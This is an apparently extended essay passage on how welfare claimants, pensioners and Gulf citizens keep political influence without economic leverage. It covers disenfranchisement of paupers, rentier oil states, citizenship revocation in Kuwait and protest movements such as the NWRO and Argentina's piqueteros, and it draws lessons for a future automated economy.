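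Family-welfare recipients met caseworkers who asked personal questions and seemed free to decide what happened to the recipients' benefits. These recipients tended to conclude that complaining was pointless or risky, and that the rest of government would not listen either. Disability recipients dealt with a more distant office that followed fixed rules, and were more likely to think that government would respond to them. Soss argues that people treat their experience of the benefits office as evidence of how government works in general, which helps explain why some act politically and others keep quiet.

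The two groups may have differed to begin with. A mother with an abusive partner, for example, might be both more likely to need welfare and less likely to vote, whatever her caseworker was like. *From Policy to Polity* (Bruch, Ferree and Soss, 2009) addressed this by using a survey that recorded much more about poor parents' lives than election surveys do. It compared three means-tested programmes. The cash programme that followed the 1996 reform supervised parents closely and could punish them. Public housing mostly applied impersonal rules. Head Start, a preschool programme, gave parents a part in running its local centres. The programmes' effects remained after accounting for differences between the people in them, and were more positive where recipients had a say and more negative where officials supervised them.

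The size of a benefit can affect whether claimants vote more than how officials treat them. Ternullo's *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy* examines Old-Age Assistance, which gave cash to destitute old people in the 1930s after intrusive and humiliating checks. An average increase in payments raised turnout in presidential elections by 0.93 percentage points in counties with many elderly residents. Extending the programme to more people had no effect on turnout. The larger payments also reduced Franklin Roosevelt's vote in Republican-leaning counties, even though he had signed the law that expanded the programme.

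Soss's pattern may not hold outside the United States. Elisabeth Gidengil surveyed 1,692 people in Ontario, Canada, and describes the results in *How do experiences with government programs shape political and civic engagement*, a post for the Midwest Political Science Association. Welfare recipients reported the worst treatment by officials, but they were no less likely than others to join a party, sign a petition or demonstrate. Bad experiences either made no difference or were associated with more political activity. Contributory benefits did little to encourage participation. Gidengil suggests that Canada's more generous benefits and its social democratic party may explain the difference from the American findings.

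People who live on state payments can therefore become either quiet or active citizens, depending partly on choices a government makes about the payment. Hiding the government's role could also keep them quiet. In an interview published as *Citizens feel disconnected from government* (2018), Suzanne Mettler said that the Earned Income Tax Credit did not make recipients feel that government had helped them, probably because its design hides the government's role. Recipients would be more likely to notice a cut to a monthly payment with the state's name on it.

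### What would survive if people never worked

Voters may also protect pensions because they think old people have earned them, because they expect to grow old themselves, or because they have elderly parents. Some of these reasons would last longer than others if new generations never had jobs.

The idea that recipients have earned their money would probably disappear first. Social Security takes contributions from wages, and Roosevelt said this gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits. A formal record of contributions isn't essential, since neither Australia's age pension nor Britain's winter fuel payment requires one. But Australians may feel that a retired nurse has earned support through forty years of work and tax. Nobody could say that about a 70-year-old who had never been able to get a job. Brookings (2016) notes that Americans favour programmes for people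 they don't expect to work, which might help such a person if the public stopped expecting anyone to work.

South Korea shows how badly old people can do without an earned entitlement. Its national pension began only in 1988, too late for many of today's oldest citizens to build up an entitlement. About 40% of people over 65 live on less than half the median income, nearly three times the average for rich countries. Old South Koreans vote in large numbers, and their votes have won them a basic pension that doesn't depend on contributions, but it is small.

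People expect to grow old whether or not they have worked. A 30-year-old who hopes to reach 70 therefore has a selfish reason to support pensions, whereas few people expect to spend years on unemployment benefit. In an automated state, most voters would have a selfish reason to support payments at every age because they would already be living on them. The owners of the machines would not share that reason, since they would never expect to need the money.

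Voters would also still care about their parents, though this would help the parents less. A son who might have to pay his mother's rent has a reason to defend her pension. But in an automated state he, like the disabled woman's train-driver brother, could defend it only with his vote.

That means much of the protection has to come from the vote, which people can use whether or not they have ever worked. Pensioners get extra influence because they turn out more than younger people do, but claimants would have no such advantage if the whole population were claimants. The protection also depends on people who live on public money keeping the vote, and on governments doing what voters want.

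### Losing the vote for taking relief

Britain and parts of the United States once took the vote away from people because they lived on public money. Under the Reform Act of 1832, a man who had received poor relief in the past year could not vote in an English borough, and Parliament kept a version of this rule until 1918. About a dozen American states had clauses excluding paupers from voting, and some still had them in the 1930s.

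Supporters of these rules thought dependent people could not vote freely. William Blackstone, the English jurist, wrote in the 1760s that property qualifications excluded people so poor that others supposed them to have "no will of their own". A landlord or employer could tell them how to vote. The same worry applies to an automated state that can stop anyone's income, but a secret ballot and a legal right to that income would deal with it without disenfranchising anyone.

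Even then, Parliament treated old people differently. In 1908 it created a means-tested pension for people over 70, who paid no contributions. The act nevertheless said that no one would lose the vote for taking the pension, while a man of 69 on poor relief still lost his. Lawmakers already thought better of pensioners than of paupers. Pensioners could hardly have won this protection through their own voting power, since the scheme had not yet begun.

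In 1918 Parliament dropped the rule that barred people on poor relief from voting. The same act gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, millions of whom the country had just needed as soldiers. This makes the reform a less reassuring precedent for a state that fights with machines instead of soldiers, though it does not prove that paupers gained the vote because the army needed men.

The idea of tying votes to tax has outlasted these laws. In 2014 the American venture capitalist Tom Perkins proposed that only people who paid at least a dollar in tax should vote, and that someone who paid a million dollars should get a million votes. He said he meant to be outrageous. Since 1964 the US Constitution has barred states from denying anyone a vote in federal elections for failing to pay a tax, so his rule would need a constitutional amendment there. In Britain an ordinary act of Parliament would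 be enough. In an automated state a rule like Perkins's could disenfranchise most citizens, who would have good reason to vote against politicians who proposed it. The danger would be greater during a slow transition, when people without jobs were still a minority.

### How much influence voters have

Even people who keep the vote may have little influence. The best-known study of "responsiveness", the degree to which policy follows what a group of citizens wants, is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). In it, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the US government then did. Taken alone, the views of middle-income Americans seemed to predict policy quite well. But when Gilens and Page also accounted for what rich people and organized interest groups wanted, the estimated independent influence of middle-income Americans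 fell to almost nothing.

Critics have weakened this result considerably. Using the same data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir argued that because the two groups' opinions are so similar, Gilens and Page's method would probably underestimate ordinary citizens' influence even if they had a lot of it.

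In newer European studies, Wouter Schakel found that Dutch policy followed the views of richer citizens much more closely than those of poorer ones, and Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found the same in Germany. Private donations matter much less in both countries' elections than in American ones, and both countries have generous welfare states. Something else must be contributing, perhaps that few members of parliament have ever been poor or worked in low-paid jobs.

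Pensioners are a partial exception to these findings, because few are rich, yet they made the British government back down over winter fuel payments. Their best-known victories, in Britain in 2025 and in America in 1981, were over cuts to payments they already had. Voters are more likely to notice when a payment disappears than when it grows more slowly than wages, as Australia's unemployment benefit has. A government could let payments to a whole population fall behind wages in the same way.

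Agreement between the rich and the middle also protects people who have little power of their own. Suppose the two groups agree on 90 proposals out of 100 and the government always does what the rich want. The middle still gets its way on those 90, and may believe its votes are the reason. In an automated state, owners would pay most of the tax and everyone else would live on it, so the two groups would probably disagree about the size of the payments. If the European findings hold there, citizens would lose most often on the decision that determined their income.

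## Gulf citizens and the generosity of oil states

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies depend on the state at least as much as pensioners do, and they can't vote their rulers out. Their governments rely largely on oil and gas revenue and don't tax their wages. These governments have still given citizens secure jobs, free healthcare and help with housing for decades, which suggests that a lack of economic leverage isn't enough to bring bad treatment.

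### Rentier and allocation states

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the standard theory of such states in the 1980s. In this theory, rent is income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield, rather than from work. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) calls a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on rent from abroad, few of its people help to produce that rent, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of that time, oil brought in more than 90% of government revenue but employed at most 3% of workers.

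Foreign oil companies and refineries will pay Kuwait for its oil whether or not most Kuwaitis have jobs. A landlord's income, by contrast, depends on tenants who earn wages, so a country can't live on that kind of rent unless many of its people work.

Luciani contrasted production states, which tax their own economies and so need them to grow, with allocation states, which receive money from abroad and mainly hand it out. He counted a country as an allocation state if its government got more than 40% of its revenue from oil or other foreign sources and spent a large share of national income.

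Beblawi and Luciani both expected citizens of such states to demand little say in government. Beblawi argued that this was because they paid almost no tax. Luciani added that a man unhappy with his share does better to seek a favour, such as a contract or a post for his son, than to join others in demanding new rules. These arguments may explain why citizens stay quiet, but not why rulers pay them so much. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' work or taxes could keep the money, as some do.

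### Jobs, homes and cash

Kuwait began sharing its oil money in the early 1950s, when the emir, Abdullah al-Salim, bought land from leading families for far more than it was worth. The state later provided free schools and hospitals, cheap electricity, housing and, above all, jobs. About four in five working Kuwaitis have government jobs. Beblawi observed that civil servants in the oil states usually saw their main duty as being in the office during working hours. A columnist writes in Zawya's *Kuwait forecasts record $31.96bln budget deficit* that the government must find work for more than 15,000 new graduates a year.

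Kuwait plans to spend 76% of its 2026–27 budget on salaries and subsidies, according to Zawya's *Kuwait forecasts $31.9bln fiscal deficit in FY'26-'27 budget* (2026). That comes to about $43,000 per citizen, although some of it pays foreign staff and foreigners also use the subsidized electricity. A Kuwaiti ministry clerk with little to do lives on public money, as a welfare claimant does, but he calls it a salary and doesn't have to prove that he is looking for work.

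Saudi Arabia has many more citizens and gives each of them less. It relies more on quotas that require private companies to hire Saudis, and on the Citizen's Account, a means-tested benefit introduced in 2017 to compensate poorer households for rising energy prices. In November 2026 the programme paid 3 billion riyals to households containing more than 9.9 million people, about half of all Saudis, according to Okaz. The average household got 1,469 riyals, or about $390. In November 2019 the programme covered more than 12.6 million people but paid only 962 riyals per household, as Arab News reported in *Saudi Citizen Account deposits SR2.6 billion for beneficiaries*.

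The Citizen's Account makes up about 2.5% of Saudi government spending. It has paid recipients 108 times in a row, but the king could still end it. On 25 November he extended it for one more year, according to the Saudi news site Akhbaar24 (2026).

### How much money there is to share

Perhaps these governments are generous simply because they are rich. A rough test is to divide their income by the number of people entitled to share it.

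| Country | Income counted | Divided by | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 2025–26 | Government revenue of 16.5 billion dinars | 1.5 million citizens | About $36,000 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Government revenue of 1.19 trillion riyals | 19.6 million citizens | About $16,000 |
| Oman, 1995–2014 | Natural resource rents, yearly average | All inhabitants | Just over $8,000 |
| Equatorial Guinea, 1995–2014 | Natural resource rents, yearly average | All inhabitants | Just over $8,000 |

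The revenue figures come from Zawya's *Kuwait reports deficit of $23.09bln in FY 2025-2026* and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia approves SR1.39tn budget for 2027*. The numbers of citizens come from The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026) and the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The last two rows measure something different from the others, because companies keep part of the rent and a government may have other income. For a closer comparison, Saudi Arabia's oil revenue alone was about $8,000 per citizen in 2025.

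Kuwait gives its citizens more than Saudi Arabia does, and it can afford to. But income doesn't explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per head and were each ruled by one autocrat for at least two decades. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare child deaths in the two countries. In Oman, deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Equatorial Guinea's income of $8,000 a head would come to $40,000 a year for a family of five, yet most families lived in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the money.

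### Fear of revolt

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what each ruler feared. They argue that rulers with oil money normally share it with a few allies, but build schools and clinics for everyone if they face a movement that could rouse the whole population against them. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, left-wing rebels held much of the province of Dhofar. Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 from his uncle, whose terror had already killed or driven out much of the population, including most people who might have led an opposition. For years Obiang also used Moroccan soldiers as his bodyguards, so his safety didn't depend on the loyalty of his own citizens.

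The Arab uprisings of 2011 are a second test, and the timing fits. In January, three days after Tunisia's president fled, Kuwait announced a grant of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) for every citizen and more than a year of free basic food. Officially, this marked several national anniversaries. In February and March, the Saudi king announced packages worth about $130 billion, or roughly $7,000 per citizen, to be spent over several years. They included 500,000 homes, a minimum wage for state employees and a benefit for the unemployed. They also included 60,000 posts in the interior ministry, which runs the police, so part of the money went to hiring some citizens to control the others.

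Payments did not always prevent protests. Bahrain's king promised 1,000 Bahraini dinars to every family, but mass protests began a few days later, and Saudi and Emirati forces helped him to restore control. In Qatar, which had almost no protests, the government raised civil servants' basic pay by 60% that September. Its rulers may have shared their neighbours' fear of unrest, or they may have had more money than they needed.

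Drago and Laine doubt that a bought peace lasts, and the revolt model also predicts that it won't. Oman is evidence against this, because the sultan went on expanding public services for decades after the Dhofar rebellion ended in the mid-1970s. Either he still feared revolt, or something else sustained the spending.

### Rival sheikhs, parliament and entitlements

Rivalry within ruling families is one possible explanation for this generosity. A sheikh who hopes to rule needs supporters, and he can win them by handing out ministry jobs. Jill Crystal's history of Kuwait and Qatar describes rulers who used oil money to buy out the merchant families who had once financed them, and cultivated ordinary citizens as new allies. If rivalry were the main cause, benefits should shrink when one prince defeats the rest. Saudi Arabia introduced value-added tax (VAT) in January 2018, two months after Crown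 Prince Mohammed bin Salman detained many princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. But the price of oil had collapsed in 2014, so the government needed the money whoever was in charge.

Kuwait also had a parliament that could question ministers and force them out. Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that it gave real power to ordinary Kuwaitis, most of whom lived on state salaries and wanted the government to spend on jobs rather than on helping business. In 2016 the government raised petrol prices by up to 83%. MPs objected, the emir called an early election, and the opposition won almost half the seats. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have been at least as generous without such a parliament. Herb's account therefore explains the form of Kuwait's generosity better than it explains why Gulf states are generous.

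He traces the parliament to Iraq's claim to Kuwait in 1961, a few days after Kuwait became independent. The emir needed to show that Kuwaitis wanted a separate country, so the following year he agreed to a constitution and an elected assembly. Citizens had little labour or tax to bargain with, but their loyalty was useful against Iraq.

Hertog's *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010) best explains why payments outlast the reasons for starting them. In the 1950s and 1960s, Saudi princes could design the state almost as they liked. By the 1980s, every ministry had employees and contractors who expected to be paid, and each of them could obstruct change. In September 2016 the Saudi government cut its employees' allowances, then restored them seven months later, after calls for protests had spread online. There was no parliament to object, so the employees' expectations and the fear of unrest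 were apparently enough to reverse the cuts.

Together, these explanations suggest that rulers begin sharing money when they need supporters, and then find it hard to stop. This is encouraging for people who win a payment early in a transition to automation, but not for those who wait until their government has no reason to fear them.

### What happens when the money falls

Gulf governments have still cut benefits, usually with some compensation. Saudi Arabia tripled VAT to 15% in 2020 and stopped a monthly cost-of-living allowance. Its non-oil revenue rose from 166 billion riyals in 2015 to 505 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia projects 2027 budget deficit at 3.6% of GDP*. Drago and Laine give oil's share of revenue as 75%, but the forecast for 2025 was down to 54%, according to Martin's *Saudi sees ample room to keep borrowing to fund diversification* (2025). At that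 share, Saudi Arabia is still an allocation state by Luciani's definition.

Saudis pay VAT but still have no elected national parliament, which is evidence against the idea that taxes give people a voice. They gained some social freedoms in these years, and women have been allowed to drive since 2018. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues suspect that VAT may be too indirect to provoke demands. Fear is at least as likely an explanation. In 2023 a Saudi court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his posts and videos online. Another court later changed the sentence to 30 years in prison.

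In 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Kuwait ships its oil. Kuwaiti oil production fell from 2.58 million barrels a day to an average of 989,000 between March and May, according to Arab News' *Kuwait’s AA- rating holds firm despite oil export disruptions*. It had recovered to 1.9 million by the end of October. Despite the lost revenue, Kuwait kept paying salaries because it can borrow and has a sovereign fund with liquid assets worth more than six times its yearly national income. The National Bank of Kuwait expects new taxes on selected goods in 2027, but they would bring in only about 200 million dinars a year, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site.

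Saudi Arabia has less to fall back on. EnterpriseAM's *Saudi deficits set to persist through 2029* (2026) quotes the economist Justin Alexander, who counts 12 deficits in 13 years. Electricity and water charges will change in January 2027, and the king has ordered a monthly allowance of 500 riyals for government employees, pensioners and people on social security to help with the cost. In Arab News' *Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures*, a retired teacher offers "sincere gratitude to the Kingdom’s leadership". She may well mean it, but after al-Ghamdi's sentence, we can infer little from a retired Saudi teacher's public thanks about what she would say if she could complain safely. Pettit would call her position domination, however comfortably she lives.

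### The people who do the work

Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait but get far less from the state than citizens do. Only about a third of the 4.5 million residents are citizens. Foreigners build the roads, clean the offices, nurse the sick and do nearly all the other jobs in private companies. They don't get Kuwaiti pensions or housing, they can't vote, and the government can deport them.

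Under the *kafala* system, a foreign worker needs a local sponsor. Beblawi describes citizens who lent their names to foreign professionals and traders for a share of the proceeds, which turned citizenship into a kind of financial asset. The employer usually sponsors a labourer or maid, who can lose the right to stay by leaving the job without permission. Saudi Arabia has made it easier for many workers to change jobs since 2021, but domestic workers have benefited much less.

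Migrants are more useful to Gulf economies than citizens are, yet they are not better off, because being useful does not by itself give them leverage. Although Kuwait could not run without its migrants, it can replace any one of them from a large supply of workers abroad. When Bangladeshi cleaners went on strike there in 2008, the government responded by setting a minimum wage of 40 dinars a month, about $150, for cleaners on government contracts, but it also deported hundreds of the strikers.

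The Gulf therefore counts heavily against the idea that states look after people according to what they contribute. A theory based on leverage fits the treatment of migrants, who have little of it, but can't explain why citizens, who have hardly any economic leverage either, do so much better. A Saudi citizen must currently earn 4,000 riyals a month to count fully towards a company's hiring quota, and Arab News' *King Salman orders measures to support citizens* reports that the threshold will rise to 6,000. Foreign workers have no such protection. In November 2026 the king also let the unemployment insurance fund support employees of struggling companies for up to three months, and The National's *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows* (2026) specifies that the employees must be Saudi.

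### Who counts as a citizen

When benefits depend on citizenship, whoever decides who is a citizen also decides who gets them. One example is the Bidoon of Kuwait, whose name comes from the Arabic for "without", as in without nationality. Most descend from nomadic tribes whom the state did not register as citizens at independence in 1961, and it now classes them as illegal residents. Estimates of their number run from about 90,000 to 120,000. Saaed (2026), in *Deprivation of nationality in the Gulf*, describes Khadija, a Bidoon woman who had to stay at home with her sister because the family couldn't afford school fees, while citizens' children went to school free.

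Before Iraq invaded in 1990, Bidoon made up much of the rank and file of Kuwait's army and police, as Human Rights Watch documented in 1995. Most did not get citizenship for being useful to the state in this way, and the government dismissed many of them after the war.

Since 2024 Kuwait's government has been stripping people of their citizenship. Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved parliament that May and suspended parts of the constitution. In *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, written for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Stockwood (2026) estimates that about 70,000 people have lost their nationality. Including their dependants, the estimate is 250,000 to 300,000 people, or up to a fifth of all citizens. These numbers are uncertain because the government publishes no total, but a UN expert regards 70,000 as a minimum.

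Many of the victims are women who married Kuwaitis. Martín's *Decenas de miles de mujeres kuwaitíes, en un limbo apátrida* describes how the law had required them to give up their original nationality before becoming Kuwaiti, so they had no other passport. People learned that they had lost their citizenship from lists of names in the newspapers. They could also lose their jobs, pensions, bank accounts, healthcare and subsidized housing, and they could not challenge the decision in court. The government has let some of the wives keep their jobs or businesses.

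Kuwait's government says it is revoking the citizenship of people who obtained it by fraud or who illegally hold a second nationality. But Stockwood (2026), in *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality*, documents revocations against political opponents too. Wealth does not guarantee protection either. A billionaire was among 415 people who lost their citizenship in October 2026, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

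This is also a test of whether parliament had been protecting benefits. Nearly two years after the emir dissolved it, the draft budget still devoted about three-quarters of spending to salaries and subsidies, so the Kuwaitis who remain citizens have largely kept what they had. But fewer people now qualify. According to Sergie's *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* (2026), the interior minister said the state needed the new law partly to prevent abuse of welfare benefits. Solenoid_Entity predicted that a universal payment would gather exclusions one unpopular group at a time. Kuwait is excluding people by removing their citizenship, so benefits can still be called universal among those who remain citizens.

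Bahrain has also revoked citizenship, and has used this power more openly against dissidents. It stripped more than 1,000 people of their nationality between 2012 and 2020, though the king restored it to 551 of them in 2019 after pressure from human rights organizations.

### Does oil prevent democracy?

Gulf citizens' lack of political rights might be a result of oil, or these countries might have been autocracies anyway. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income, religion and other differences. It found some evidence for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, pays for stronger security forces, and makes a country rich without the education and industrial jobs that usually help people organize.

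Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't show what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil. They followed individual countries, in some cases from as early as 1800, and found that these countries generally did not become less democratic as their resource income grew. Herb (2005) had earlier argued that because oil makes countries richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, each oil state should be compared with the poorer country it would otherwise have been. By that comparison, oil did no consistent harm to democracy.

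Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized their oil industries, and dictators had far more money to spend on staying in power. Anar Ahmadov (2014) analyzed 29 earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied considerably by region. Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer.

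Drago and Laine cite Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), who found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil mostly escaped the damage it can do to democracy. Norway is the usual example. Citizens of today's democracies would enter an automated economy with votes, parties and courts that Saudis never had, so their political prospects need not be as bleak as the Gulf precedent suggests. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay tax and serve in its army, so its democracy has never been tested under a state that could do without their contributions.

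### How AI revenue would differ from oil revenue

AI could resemble oil in the ways that matter most to Beblawi. Data centres are expensive to build and employ few people, and a handful of companies could earn most of the income. Drago and Laine's comparison with rentier states depends on this resemblance.

Gulf governments own their oil companies, whereas private companies own most advanced AI. A government would have to tax these companies before it had any revenue to share, and they can move some of their business abroad, which is impossible with an oilfield. In this respect, AI states would start out more like the oil states of the 1950s than those of today. Andersen and Ross's results suggest that the danger to democracy would grow if an autocratic government took over the revenue itself. But leaving the revenue with the companies would not help citizens unless the companies chose to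 be generous.

Only a few countries would receive AI income from abroad. A country that exported AI services could live on foreign payments, much as Kuwait does. A country that had to import them could lose wage tax revenue and gain no rent to replace it, so its government might be unable to afford Kuwait's generosity even if it wanted to match it. Even exporters might earn less than they hope, because oil is profitable due to its scarcity, whereas competition between many similar AI systems could push prices down.

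Drago and Laine point out that AI, unlike oil, does not run out, which removes one reason for rulers to develop their people's skills. Oil states also still need people. Kuwait, for example, imports labourers and recruits citizens to its police. A ruler with robots and autonomous weapons would need neither, and would be more like Obiang with his foreign bodyguard than any Gulf monarch.

Finally, the United States would have to share the money among many more people. Giving about 340 million Americans Saudi Arabia's $16,000 each would cost about $5.4 trillion a year, roughly what the federal government already collects. Matching Kuwait's $36,000 would cost more than $12 trillion. Kuwait can afford that amount because most of its residents don't get a share.

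## Protest by people who have no work to withhold

Gulf rulers shared their oil money when they feared their subjects might overthrow them. Welfare claimants can rarely threaten a government's survival, but some have won money or rights by blocking something other people needed, such as a road or an office. This is disruptive power, the influence people gain by breaking rules or stopping activity that others depend on. Strikes are the usual way to use it, but people without jobs have had to find other ways.

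### Why disruption might beat organization

In a 1963 article, Piven and Cloward argued that poor people lack ordinary political influence and must rely on "militant boycotts, sit-ins, traffic tie-ups, and rent strikes" (quoted in Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?*). In their book *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they tested the idea on four American movements: the unemployed and the industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement. Dissent's *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critical review, sums up the book's lesson as "mass defiance".

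Piven and Cloward argued that people gain power when they stop doing what institutions need them to do, as when workers stay away from a factory or tenants withhold rent. How much power they gain depends on who needs what they were doing. Piven and Cloward thought that some people are so cut off from the economy that they can withhold only their good behaviour, by rioting.

They also thought such moments pass quickly and that leaders waste them by recruiting members and setting up committees. A new organization needs money and access to officials, who offer both while the unrest frightens them. When it ends, the officials lose interest, and the organization has given up its best chance for very little.

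Phenomenal World (2020) notes that this argument was controversial, and not only among the organizations the book described. William Gamson's 1975 study of 53 American protest groups supports half of it. Groups willing to use disruptive tactics did better than others, but so did formally organized groups.

### The National Welfare Rights Organization

In 1966 Piven and Cloward published a plan in *The Nation*. They estimated that about half of the Americans entitled to welfare did not receive it. They argued that if activists persuaded all of them to claim, cities and states would run out of money, and Washington would have to introduce a guaranteed income. George Wiley, a chemist and civil rights organizer, liked the plan but wanted an organization with members, so he founded the National Welfare Rights Organization (NWRO) that year. Most of its members were Black mothers who received family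 welfare. Membership peaked at about 25,000 in 1969, when more than 1.5 million families were on the programme.

In New York, the members' most effective tactic relied on a little-known rule that let welfare offices pay "special grants" for necessities a household lacked, such as beds or winter coats. Local groups handed out checklists of these items, and claimants went to the office together and refused to leave until staff had dealt with their requests. Offices often paid, because the rules allowed the requests and caseworkers could do nothing else while the waiting room was full.

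In 1968 the authorities replaced most special grants with a flat payment of $100 a year per person. Claimants now got the money without asking, which helped people who had been too shy or too busy to protest. But claimants no longer had a reason to crowd into the office or join the NWRO, and its membership in the city collapsed.

In Nevada, the organization disrupted a more valuable target, the Las Vegas casinos, after the state cut or ended benefits for thousands of claimants it accused of cheating. In March 1971 protesters marched into Caesars Palace and stopped the gambling for about an hour. A week later they sat down in the road outside the casinos. A federal judge soon ordered the state to restore the benefits because it had not offered claimants the hearings that the Supreme Court had required in *Goldberg v. Kelly* the year before. The marches cost the casinos money, but the judge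 might have ruled the same way without them.

The NWRO's biggest fight was over a guaranteed income. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a minimum of $1,600 a year for a family of four. The NWRO demanded $5,500 and campaigned against his plan, which had a work requirement and offered less than northern states already paid. Poor families in the South would have gained much from the plan. The House of Representatives passed versions of it twice, but it failed in the Senate, where conservatives thought it too generous and some liberals thought it too low. Congress did create a national minimum income in 1972, but only for old, blind and disabled people. The NWRO went bankrupt in 1975.

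The number of families on welfare rose from about 1 million in 1965 to about 3 million in 1972. Piven and Cloward credited the riots and the flood of new applications, and gave very little credit to the NWRO. But most states let inflation erode the payments, which lost nearly half their value between 1970 and the mid-1990s. Acemoglu and Robinson's model of revolt predicts that concessions will erode in this way when the people receiving them can no longer threaten anyone.

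### Did riots enlarge the welfare rolls?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether disorder led to growth in welfare caseloads. Albritton (1979), in *Social Amelioration through Mass Insurgency?*, used the data behind Piven and Cloward's claim that it did, and found that the data did not support a link. He offered a rival explanation for the growth, and Piven and Cloward (1979) replied in the same journal.

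Comparing cities can easily miss the effect of a riot. If a riot in Detroit frightened Congress into relaxing welfare rules everywhere, caseloads would rise as fast in quiet cities as in Detroit, and the comparison would show no effect even though the riot caused the whole increase. But caseloads would also rise in every city if riots had no effect and the growth had some other national cause.

Fording (2001), in *The Political Response to Black Insurgency*, tested two theories of why governments respond to unrest. In the first, called pluralism, politicians learn of a grievance from a riot and try to address it, as they would for any other group. In the second, they mainly want order and will use welfare or prison to get it. Fording compared Black political violence in American states during the 1960s and 1970s with the shares of people on family welfare and in prison. The results mostly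 supported the second theory. This is less encouraging for protesters, because a government that only wants order can switch from welfare to prison.

More recently, *The squeaky wheel gets the grease* (Çemen and Yörük, 2022) examined 54 countries between 2002 and 2015 and found that social assistance, meaning aid for the poor that does not depend on contributions, tended to reach more people after riots. General strikes and peaceful demonstrations had no statistically significant effect. People who can't strike may still be at a disadvantage, because unions usually strike over wages, pensions and jobs, and gains there might not show up in figures on aid to the poor. The link with riots was also stronger in emerging economies than in rich countries.

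Governments may even direct aid to places where they fear unrest. *Welfare provision as political containment*, a study of Turkey, found that Kurdish identity was the main factor in who had access to social assistance. It concludes that the Turkish government gives aid where poor people become politically active, and not simply where people are poor. Poor people who are not politically active would get less aid under such a policy.

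### Argentina's road-blockers

In the early 1990s Argentina privatized its state oil company, YPF, which then cut most of its jobs in Cutral Có and Plaza Huincul, two towns in Patagonia that had grown up around it. In June 1996, after the provincial governor cancelled a deal for a fertilizer plant, residents blocked the national highway for about a week.

A dismissed oil worker can't shut down a refinery by striking, but he and his neighbours can block the lorries that pass his town. Firms that have never employed him lose money from the delay and complain to the governor. In some ways a blockade is easier than a strike, because people who have never had a job can join in and protesters give up no wages.

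A judge arrived with the gendarmerie, a militarized police force, to clear the road. She found thousands of people there, decided the case was outside her jurisdiction and left with the troops. The governor then came and signed an agreement. But during another blockade the following April, police shot dead Teresa Rodríguez, a young domestic worker.

Road-blocking spread to other provinces and then to the suburbs of Buenos Aires, and the protesters became known as *piqueteros*, or picketers. Many demanded places on Plan Trabajar, a programme that paid the unemployed up to 200 pesos a month, then worth $200, for work on community projects. The political scientist Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found in 2006 that the national government had taken protest into account, along with need and party politics, when it divided such places among provinces.

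The economy collapsed in 2001, and protests that December brought down President Fernando de la Rúa. His successors introduced a payment of 150 pesos a month for unemployed heads of household, which reached about 2 million people by 2003. With more than a fifth of the workforce unemployed, any government would have been under pressure to act, so the roadblocks don't fully explain the payment.

They did win a lasting role in running the programmes. Their organizations managed work projects, helped decide who got a place and certified attendance. This gave them a steady supply of members, but it also gave organizers power over claimants, some of whom complained that they would lose their places if they did not march.

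### "Who blocks does not get paid"

Javier Milei became president in December 2023 and attacked this arrangement within days. Patricia Bullrich, his security minister, ordered federal forces to clear road blockades, even if traffic could take another route, according to La Voz, an Argentine newspaper. Hoy Día reported that her protocol also included a register of social organizations and a plan to charge protesters for the cost of policing them. Claimants could call a telephone line, 134, to report organizations that pressed them to protest. Before the first big march, on 20 December, Bullrich said the line had already received about 5,000 complaints, La Voz reported.

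Sandra Pettovello, the minister in charge of benefits, announced the other half of the policy, "el que corta no cobra" ("whoever blocks doesn't get paid"). According to La Voz, she said that nobody could force claimants to march by threatening their benefits, and that only those who marched and blocked the street would lose theirs. She stopped checking attendance certificates from the organizations and promised to remove these groups as intermediaries. She also pointed out that the government was doubling the child allowance, which it paid directly to families.

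In 1996 the residents of Cutral Có received no monthly payment that the government could stop. By 2023 more than a million people received the main work benefit, and the government could act against protesters by stopping payments that earlier protesters had won. Direct payment freed claimants from organizers who abused their power, but it also left each claimant to deal with the ministry alone.

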